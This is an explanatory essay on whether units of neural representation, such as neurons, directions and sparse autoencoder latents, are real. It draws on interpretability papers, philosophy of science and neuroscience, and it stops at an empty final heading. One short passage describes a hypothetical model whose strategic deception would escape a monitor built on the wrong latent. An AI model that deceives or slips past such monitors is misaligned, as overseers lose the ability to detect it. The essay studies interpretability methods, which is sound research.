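# How to decide whether a proposed unit of neural representation is real

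## What is a unit of neural representation?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A unit of neural representation is a proposed building block of the activity inside those layers. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable thing and that the activity as a whole is a combination of such units. Candidates include single neurons, directions in the space of possible activity, and the learned elements of tools such as sparse autoencoders. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, depends on which units researchers choose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, call identifying the correct components the first step of the programme. A researcher who finds a promising candidate must still work out whether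 it belongs to the network or is an artefact of the analysis method or the data.

### Activation vectors and directions

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Real activation vectors often have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the geometry. Suppose a layer with three neurons produces a = (2, 1, 2). Each entry is the activity of one neuron, and the whole list is an arrow in three-dimensional space with length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

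The vector (4, 2, 4) is twice as long as a but points the same way, so the two share a direction. To measure how nearly two directions agree, researchers use cosine similarity. They multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| |b|)

For b = (1, 2, 2), which also has length 3, the result is 8/9, or about 0.89. For (1, −2, 0), it is 0 because the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). For (−2, −1, −2), which points the opposite way, it is −1.

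A neuron is one direction among infinitely many; the first neuron in this layer is (1, 0, 0). Some layers give us a good reason to single it out. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the axes different from all other directions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls them a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no privileged basis. It is a running total to which each layer adds its output. An engineer could rotate it and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically with entirely different "neurons".

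### Why single neurons disappointed

Even where the axes are special, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One possible cause is that a network stores its features along directions that do not line up with the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest case, two features on two neuron axes. If the two feature directions rotate by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain orthogonal and no information is lost. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) adds that noise during training can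 spread one feature over several neurons.

The training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

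Work from 2026 has weakened the case against neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons measured the output of the MLP (the block of a transformer layer that contains the neurons) after a matrix had mixed the neurons together. When they measured the neurons before that step, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, they found that roughly 200 neurons accounted almost fully for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. This circuit is about as compact as one made of sparse autoencoder units.

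*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are sparse learned imitations of an MLP block. Many of the learned units were close copies of single neurons, with cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 in both their input and output directions, and in late layers these copies supplied over half of all unit activations. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a learned unit, but over its full range of activity a neuron still mixed meanings. Neurons were also poor at detecting particular two-word phrases. When the best unit of each type was chosen for each phrase and tested on the text that activated it most, the transcoder's unit fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none.

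### The linear representation hypothesis

If a neuron is only one direction, perhaps other directions serve better. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that an activation vector x is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

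x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the direction for feature i and zᵢ is its strength on the current input. Only the final sum has to be linear. Computing zᵢ may take many nonlinear steps, for example when feature i is whether a text is sarcastic.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as a function from the input text to a number, which might indicate whether the text is a question or is about dogs. A feature defined this way exists independently of any model. The paper also splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the sum above. The second, linear accessibility, is that each zᵢ can be recovered from a single weighted sum of the neurons, which linear representation does not guarantee.

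The evidence depends heavily on what researchers test for. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. They also describe how Nanda and colleagues used linear classifiers to read piece positions from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The classifiers were 62–75% accurate when they labeled pieces as black or white, and 99% accurate when they labeled them as "my piece" or "your piece". Anyone who had tested only black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

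The survey distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Circular representations of weekdays count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because showing that one feature isn't a linear direction leaves open whether others are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

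### Superposition

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, but language involves far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature makes every feature whose direction overlaps with its own appear slightly active.

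Interference matters less when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features and a single neuron. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the neuron's value is the first minus the second. A value of 1 means the first feature is present, and −1 means the second is. The neuron's value is ambiguous only when it is 0, because the features cancel when both are present, giving the same value as when neither is. If each is independently present on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000.

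Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far the results from these toy networks carry over to real ones. Garg and colleagues have since proved that if at most k features are active at once, a layer needs a number of neurons proportional to about k² log m to make m features linearly readable, so the number of features can in principle grow exponentially with the width of the layer.

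### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition occurs, an analyst needs more directions than there are dimensions. Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, but a sparse autoencoder can return many more. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on activation vectors collected from one place in the network under study.

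Its first part, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which gives one number for each learned element, or latent. An activation rule then switches most latents off. The ReLU rule sets negative numbers to zero; TopK keeps only the k largest; JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned separately for each latent. The decoder multiplies each surviving number fᵢ by that latent's own direction dᵢ and adds everything up:

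x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The result x̂ is the reconstruction, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, written here for directions of length 1, with a weight λ that the researcher sets. TopK needs no such penalty because it fixes how many latents may be active.

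For example, suppose the dictionary for the earlier three-neuron layer has four directions: the three neuron axes and d₄ = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with no biases. For the vector (2, 1, 2), it gives 2, 1, 2 and 3. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3, and the decoder returns 3 × d₄ = (2, 1, 2), a perfect reconstruction from one latent.

One latent, the first axis at strength 4, approximates the vector (4, 0, 1) as (4, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding the third axis at strength 1 removes the error. With λ = 0.1, the penalised loss is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for one latent and 0.5 for two, so adding the second latent lowers the loss. With λ = 2, the losses are 9 and 10, so adding it raises the loss. Whether the analysis reports a second unit in this vector therefore depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

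The researcher also chooses the dictionary size (the total number of directions) and controls the sparsity level (the number active on one input). Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, so 34 million is not a count of the model's features. Larger dictionaries can also replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting.

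### Latents and features

A latent is a learned part of the autoencoder, made up of a rule for when to be active and a direction to add. A feature is a property of the input that the network is hypothesised to represent. The literature often uses one word for both. Templeton and colleagues call the autoencoder's units "features", while *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, uses "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" interchangeably. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose "latent" for *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, to distinguish the learned directions from the hypothesised features.

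The distinction matters as soon as a latent looks meaningful. One latent from Claude 3 Sonnet is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested such latents by having Claude 3 Opus grade how well the activating passages matched the proposed description. A high grade links the latent to a property of the text, but it doesn't show whether the network represents that property as a single unit, or whether the autoencoder built the latent from smaller units or split it off from a larger one.

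There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards properties that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network, which they admit is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of the network that cannot be decomposed further. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models pointed towards the first view.

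### One set of vectors, several sums

A low reconstruction error does not show that the network uses the proposed units, because the same vectors can be sums of different directions. The hand-worked vector (2, 1, 2) is 3 × d₄, but it is also the sum of 2, 1 and 2 times the three neuron axes. Both sums reconstruct it exactly. A sparsity criterion would select the first because it uses one direction instead of three, but the network may have computed the second.

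Sometimes the vector does not determine which directions are active. Shi and colleagues describe three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When all three are equally active, they add up to zero, just as when none are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

The problem extends to whole dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents coloured shapes. In a smaller, three-dimensional version of their example, blue is (1, 0, 0), red is (0, 1, 0), square is (0, 0, 1) and circle is (0, 0, −1), and the network represents a coloured shape by adding the colour's vector to the shape's.

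| Input | Activation vector | Dictionary of colours and shapes | Dictionary of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1, 0, 1) | blue + square | blue-square |
| Blue circle | (1, 0, −1) | blue + circle | blue-circle |
| Red square | (0, 1, 1) | red + square | red-square |
| Red circle | (0, 1, −1) | red + circle | red-circle |

Both dictionaries have four directions and reconstruct every vector perfectly. The first uses two latents per input and the second uses one. When all directions are scaled to length 1, the strengths add up to 2 in the first and √2, about 1.41, in the second. The dictionary of combinations therefore has a lower training loss, even though this network was built to work with colours and shapes.

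Different data can reverse the result. Suppose that some inputs contain a colour and no shape. The first dictionary, of colours and shapes, represents plain blue, (1, 0, 0), with one latent at strength 1. The second, of combinations, has to add half of blue-square to half of blue-circle, at a total strength of 1.41. The first dictionary has the lower loss once plain colours make up more than about 59% of the inputs. Below that share the second has the lower loss, although the network is the same. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the same point in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* with an invented word, "sidewalktree", which is efficient until someone has to describe a tree on its own. They prove that only one efficient dictionary remains under stated conditions, including a sufficiently rich variety of inputs.

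## What would it mean for such a unit to be real?

A researcher who calls a unit real could mean three things. The unit may reflect a regularity in the data, such as many texts mentioning the same bridge. It may be a structure in the network's activations, such as a direction along which activation vectors cluster. Or it may be a variable that the network computes with, so that later layers use its value and the output depends on it.

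Evidence can support one of these claims without settling the others. A network computes its activations from the data, so a strong regularity in the data is likely to leave some trace in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. In a forum post on whether autoencoders recover a model's own features, the interpretability researcher StefanHex imagines training a language model on a large text collection without Wikipedia, then training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. StefanHex expects the autoencoder to learn latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its neutral style, even though the model's training would not have led it to reserve a direction for either.

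The difference matters once someone relies on the latent. In the post's other example, an autoencoder trained on a model that plays Civilization and Risk finds a latent for strategic deception. The model actually computes with a broader variable, such as power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those two games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that arises from that variable in other settings.

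### A network that draws animals

A thought experiment separates the three claims more sharply. Imagine a network of sixty layers that draws animals on request. The first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The other thirty use these numbers to compute which shapes to draw.

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the drawing layers, using requests for many different animals. It will probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one active latent is sparser than fifty. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". The "giraffe" latent reflects a regularity in the data, since people often ask for giraffes, and a structure in the activations, since giraffes have similar measurements and their activation vectors cluster. But the drawing layers never compute with a variable for "giraffe". If the researcher sets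 the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. Someone who knew only the species latents would not have predicted this.

Real language models differ from this network in a way that favours autoencoders. They perform a huge number of tasks, but only a few on any one input, so the variables for each task are inactive most of the time. A dictionary of limited size also has to cover all the tasks. An autoencoder that used 1,000 latents for animal species would have fewer left for Latin grammar or computer code, and might do better using fifty latents for the measurements instead. The thought experiment therefore shows that an autoencoder can return the wrong variables, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

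### Dennett: shorter descriptions

By some philosophical standards, "giraffe" is real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett discusses a grid of 900 black and white dots that shows five black bars overlaid with random noise. He starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A series with a shorter description therefore has a pattern. Dennett calls a pattern real if such a description exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

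Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped 1% of them, a shorter description gives the rule for the bars and then lists the exceptions, which takes about 73 bits with an efficient code. At 25% noise the exceptions take about 730 bits, which is still a saving. At 50% they take all 900 bits, and the pattern is gone.

The same arithmetic applies to the drawing network. Suppose it draws 1,000 species equally often, all members of a species look alike, and each of the fifty measurements takes 8 bits. Listing the measurements takes 400 bits per drawing. Naming the species takes only 10 bits per drawing, plus a table of every species' measurements that takes 400,000 bits but is sent only once. After slightly more than 1,000 drawings, the species description is shorter in total, so "giraffe" passes Dennett's test although the drawing layers do not use it.

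Dennett accepts this kind of result. He produces a similar picture of bars by a nearly opposite process, scattering dots around five centres and then sharpening the edges with a filter that adjusts each dot according to its neighbours. He argues that even someone who knows which process produced the picture can reasonably ignore it and describe the data as bars. He extends the point to prediction, where one observer may bet on a simple pattern and tolerate many errors while another bets on a complicated pattern with fewer errors. If both make money, both patterns are real, and there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

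For units of representation, this standard favours testing how briefly a dictionary describes activation vectors and how well it predicts new ones. The obvious objection is that the standard counts too many units as real. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes would contain real units, and a researcher would still not know which dictionary the network uses.

### Hacking: manipulation

Ian Hacking judged whether an entity is real by what experimenters can do with it. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he argues that we are realists about electrons because physicists regularly use them as tools to produce new phenomena and investigate other parts of nature, not because physicists test hypotheses about them. Using electrons this way relies on what they cause, so physicists have to take them to be real. Hacking traced his own conversion to a friend who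 was looking for quarks on a niobium ball. The friend sprayed the ball with positrons or electrons to change its charge, and Hacking decided that whatever one can spray is real.

We can apply Hacking's criterion to a latent by adding its direction to the activation vector, or removing it, and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Critics have called the criterion too permissive. They have also called it too narrow, because nobody can manipulate some real things, such as distant galaxies.

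The drawing network shows how successful manipulation can be too permissive a test. Replacing an elephant's direction with the "giraffe" direction changes all fifty measurements at once, and the network draws a giraffe even though it has no single variable for giraffes. Changing only the neck length would be more informative, because the drawing layers can respond to that measurement separately. Hacking's full standard is also stricter than his remark about spraying. It requires experimenters to use the entity to find out about something else, so a latent that only steers the output has not yet met it.

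### Wimsatt: independent methods

William Wimsatt's standard in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) is robustness, or agreement between independent methods. The investigator tries to detect something in several independent ways and looks for what stays the same across them, then works out the conditions the agreement depends on and explains the cases where it fails. We trust that a table is there because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could affect both senses in the same way. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

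This favours looking for the same unit with different methods, random starts and networks. Wimsatt himself raises the main objection, that methods can seem independent when they are not. Psychologists who measure two traits with the same type of questionnaire may find a correlation that comes from the questionnaire. Similarly, ten autoencoders trained on the same activations, all with a penalty that encourages sparsity, might all return "giraffe" for the drawing network because of the penalty. A method without that penalty would be a better check.

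Wimsatt also describes systems whose outer boundary is robust but whose parts are not, because different criteria divide the same system in radically different ways. A layer of a neural network could be such a system. Researchers agree on its activation vectors, but they divide it into different parts depending on whether they look for neurons or sparse directions.

Mahdi Khalili has since combined recent versions of Hacking's realism about entities into a criterion close to Wimsatt's. Khalili holds that we may take properties of a certain type as real insofar as they alone can be inferred from evidence gathered in a variety of independent ways. The word "alone" makes this stricter than requiring methods to agree, because we could not draw the conclusion if a rival set of units accounted for the same evidence.

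### Boyd: clusters of properties

On Richard Boyd's account, a kind is real when mechanisms keep its properties clustered together. He developed the account with natural kinds such as biological species in mind. The members of a species need not all share a defining trait, but their traits tend to occur together because of mechanisms such as interbreeding and common descent. This is why a biologist who has studied some tigers can predict a good deal about the rest.

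A latent has a cluster of properties too, including the inputs that activate it, the direction it adds and its effects on the output. Following Boyd's account, a researcher would check whether some of these properties predict the others on new inputs, then look in the network's weights for the mechanism that connects them. But it is hard to decide which mechanism counts. In the drawing network, the first thirty layers tie a giraffe's measurements together by producing them all from one word, while the drawing layers leave each measurement free to vary. Whether "giraffe" is a real kind in this network therefore depends on which layers the researcher considers.

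### Four criteria from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with brains, and in surveys they report being very uncertain about which findings count as evidence for a representation. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence under four criteria. Its opening example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The right-hand column below applies the criteria to a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

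| Criterion | Face area | Bridge latent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Its activity carries information about faces | Its activity reveals whether a text is about the bridge |
| Specificity | Most changes in its activity occur only when the face changes | Little besides the bridge changes its activity |
| Invariance | It responds to a face whatever the position or lighting | It responds to the bridge in any language or style |
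| Functionality | It makes information about faces available to other processes, such as choosing an action | Later layers use its activity |

Sensitivity and specificity have exact definitions in information theory. Let s be the feature of interest and r the neural response. The entropy H measures uncertainty about a quantity, and the mutual information I(s; r) measures how much knowing either s or r reduces uncertainty about the other.

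sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Suppose half the apples are ripe, so H(s) is 1 bit. The response has four equally common levels, so H(r) is 2 bits. Two levels occur only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones. The response then determines ripeness, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the sensitivity is 1. The specificity is only 0.5, because half of the variation in the response is unrelated to ripeness. A polysemantic neuron likewise has low specificity for each thing it responds to.

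The results also depend on which other features the experimenter considers. If ripe apples are always red, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. To separate the two, the experimenter needs apples that can be green when ripe. If the response then carries no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour, it was a response to colour. A researcher could test the drawing network in the same way by asking for a giraffe with a short neck. If the "giraffe" latent weakens, it was tracking measurements that normally go with giraffes.

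Sensitivity, specificity and invariance all compare the response with the stimulus, while functionality concerns the response's effect on later processing. Activity can spread to a brain area that plays no part in judging ripeness, and that area would then carry information about ripeness without contributing to the decision to eat. Of the four criteria, only functionality tests whether a unit is a variable that the system computes with. Testing it requires causal evidence, because correlations between the unit and the input don't show whether the system uses the unit.

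Some represented quantities, such as an observer's uncertainty, belong to the observer's beliefs and not to the stimulus. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) applies the four criteria to this case. Experimenters have to estimate uncertainty indirectly, for instance from how widely the dots in an image are scattered or from how unsure people say they are. Some then look for brain activity that rises and falls with the estimate. Others start from an assumption about how neurons encode uncertainty, use it to calculate uncertainty from neural activity, and compare the result with people's reports. Training a sparse autoencoder resembles the second approach, because it starts from the assumption that activation vectors are sparse sums. But researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it, which involves nothing equivalent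 to the comparison with people's reports.

### Smith's doubts

A counter in a program loop is another variable with no counterpart in the input. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses this example in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong feature hypothesis assumes that all or nearly all features are directions (the strong linear representation hypothesis) and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation (monosemanticity). If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. But a network could store a loop counter as a direction, and someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to make sense of it.

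Smith also doubts that the world comes divided into simple concepts. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. Training an autoencoder with a bigger dictionary does not settle this, since with enough latents it could give every data point its own latent.

Smith's most general argument comes from Dennett's work on mental representation. A chess player, human or machine, might choose a move by consulting an internal picture of the board, but would still have to choose a move based on that picture, which is more or less the original problem. If this step relies on a further representation, the problem recurs. At some point the system must act through mechanisms that do not represent the rule they follow. Smith calls knowledge of such a rule tacit. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move because a search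 200 moves deep gave it a better expected value, there may be no internal variable that contains the reason.

The regress is a good argument against explaining everything a network does by explicit units, but it doesn't count against any particular unit, and Smith doesn't claim otherwise. In the post, Smith describes the weak linear representation hypothesis as well supported and argues that autoencoders can be useful even if the strong one is false. Smith was more confident in a later review of the post, writing that the title should have said "is wrong". The version Smith finds more defensible treats directions as the network's internal format without promising that people can interpret them, but Smith remains sceptical of that too.

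A reader of the post asked how any experiment could distinguish a network without such units from one whose units people cannot understand. Smith suggested looking for a structure that clearly has a function in the network but does not fit the description in terms of directions.

### Realists and pragmatists

Realists about atoms think that activation vectors have a correct decomposition that researchers can find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg look for conditions under which only one efficient dictionary is possible. Hu and colleagues (2026) require that no other sparse combination of atoms yields the same activation vector. On this view, the two dictionaries for coloured shapes show only that the inputs were too limited, and more varied inputs would rule out one of them. Realism does not require monosemanticity, since an atom could be unique and still make no sense to people. But uniqueness concerns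 structure in the activations, so even if the only sparse decomposition of the drawing network's activations were a list of species, that list would still misdescribe how the network draws.

Pragmatists judge a decomposition by what researchers can do with it. Leask and colleagues, who compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes, recommend either finding another method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with different random starts learn partly different latents, and they regard the latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. Both conclusions are about sparse autoencoders, so one can accept them and still believe that the network has a correct decomposition that autoencoders fail to find.

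Pragmatism also limits what a researcher may claim. StefanHex points out that if latents are only convenient descriptions, there is no reason to expect them to match how the model works, yet people often say that the model understands the world through them. The post proposes a test for that stronger claim. Someone receives five latents from a trained autoencoder and five invented ones with similar properties, and must tell them apart by examining the model, using at most one prompt and without access to the dataset. The test can be passed in small toy networks because their weights visibly line up with the feature directions.

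How real a unit needs to be depends on what a researcher wants to use it for. Smith notes that finding an example of worrying behaviour requires only that the network represents that behaviour explicitly. Some researchers have proposed showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one. That plan fails if the model can do dangerous things without an explicit feature for them.

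## Would random structure pass the same tests?

The usual evidence for a latent is a readable label. A researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly, notices that they all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and concludes that the network has a unit for the bridge. This evidence is weak if the same procedure often gives readable labels to things the network never learned. Researchers can check this with a null model, a comparison case that lacks the structure in question. If a network with random weights or a dictionary of random directions scores as well as its trained counterpart, a good score is not evidence that training produced the unit.

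### Scoring a label

Dictionaries can contain millions of latents, so language models now do most of the labelling. One model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description. Another, the judge, reads only the description and some new texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. The interpretability score rises with the judge's accuracy.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of this test. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 activating texts and wrote a description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then used the description to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the latent. The score was the fraction it classified correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5.

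In another version, called fuzzing, the judge gets each text with particular words marked and predicts whether the latent is active on them. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, for which chance is again 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

Both versions depend on the explainer as well as the latent, so a vague description can give a clear latent a low score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this by scoring latents without written descriptions.

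### What the strongest examples hide

The texts that activate a unit most strongly are a small and unusual sample of its behaviour. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single neurons and other directions in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences from one text collection often suggested a single clear concept, but its top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. They argued that this happens partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

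Activating examples also can't show where a latent should have been active but wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating texts for a latent, asked it for ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They used a dictionary of about a million latents trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, most were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 were active on half or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Poor generated texts don't explain these failures, because human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine activating texts. A label can therefore accurately describe the texts that activate a latent without reliably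 predicting when the latent will be active.

The choice of test texts can hide errors in the label too. Zhang and Wang (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026) imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. If the test texts are a random sample, probably none of them mentions either. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the judge predicts each time that the latent will be inactive, and is right. Choosing half the test texts from those that activate the latent, as Korznikov and colleagues did, solves this particular problem.

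Units that are active on almost everything cause the opposite problem. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict clinical trial outcomes, tested whether units were active on passages written to fit their labels, then repeated the test with passages written for a different unit's label. Autoencoder latents were active on only 2–4% of the mismatched passages, but neurons and random directions were active on 36–66%. Activity on a matching passage is therefore much weaker evidence for the label of a neuron or a random direction.

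### The most dominant latents

An average score gives every latent in a dictionary equal weight, although some contribute far more than others. Zhang and Wang call a latent's share of the activity on an input its dominance:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + …)

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i is active on input x. If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the activity on an input.

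Zhang and Wang sorted latents into quarters by average dominance and tested each quarter separately, across more than 600 autoencoders. Their judge saw a description and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and had to order them. Guessing succeeds one time in six. The judge succeeded in 61.8% of cases for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest.

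The deficit is small and varies across designs. It reached 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, and 5.1 points for TopK. JumpReLU and Gated showed no significant deficit. The overall deficit remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, swapped the explainer and judge models, or compared latents that were active equally often. It also appeared in artificial data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as judge.

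Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if the directions they add had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. In one autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one made the model favour the same next word in a set of test prompts. A label score counts these as two successes, even though they add nearly the same thing. Dominant latents are likely to fill much of a dictionary-based explanation of a particular output, so an average over all latents overstates how clear that explanation will be.

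### Can benchmarks recognise a better autoencoder?

Besides scoring labels, researchers test what latents can do. In sparse probing, they pick the one or few latents whose activity best separates two kinds of text, such as French and other languages, and measure how accurately a simple classifier can tell the texts apart using only those latents. In RAVEL, a causal editing test, they try to change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. SAEBench, a widely used suite, includes these tests and several others.

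Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six benchmarks, in part by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Most of the scores were fairly steady, but a difference between two single runs of one-latent probing has to exceed about 0.035 to be meaningful. For interpretability scores, the threshold was about 0.016 when each run sampled 1,000 latents.

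Chanin also built artificial activations out of known features and included a perfect autoencoder whose latents matched 4,096 of those features. Spurious correlation removal, a test that deletes latents to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute such as gender, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, a test of whether deleting latents damages one classifier and spares related ones, were essentially uncorrelated with true quality at its standard setting. In some settings, scores on both tests fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, and Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

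Sparse probing did better. Its one-latent version had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. With 16 latents, however, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, so it hardly distinguished between them, even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even that separated variants of the same design poorly.

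### What each null model keeps

A null model should remove only the structure being tested. Shuffling every number in an activation vector would destroy all the structure at once, so a better score on the real activations than on the shuffled ones would show very little. Researchers therefore randomise one part and keep as much of the rest of the network, data and method as they can.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What it destroys or replaces |
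|---|---|---|
| Random network weights | The text, the architecture and a fully trained autoencoder | What the network learned |
| Random dictionary directions | The trained network and an encoder that can learn when each latent is active | The learned choice of what each latent adds |
| Random activation patterns | The trained network and a decoder that can learn what each latent adds | The learned choice of which inputs activate each latent |
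| Synthetic data with known features | Sparse sums of overlapping directions | The network and the language |

Experimenters build known structure into synthetic data so they can check whether a method finds it. The other comparisons use random versions, which show what the method reports when some of the structure is missing.

### Networks with random weights

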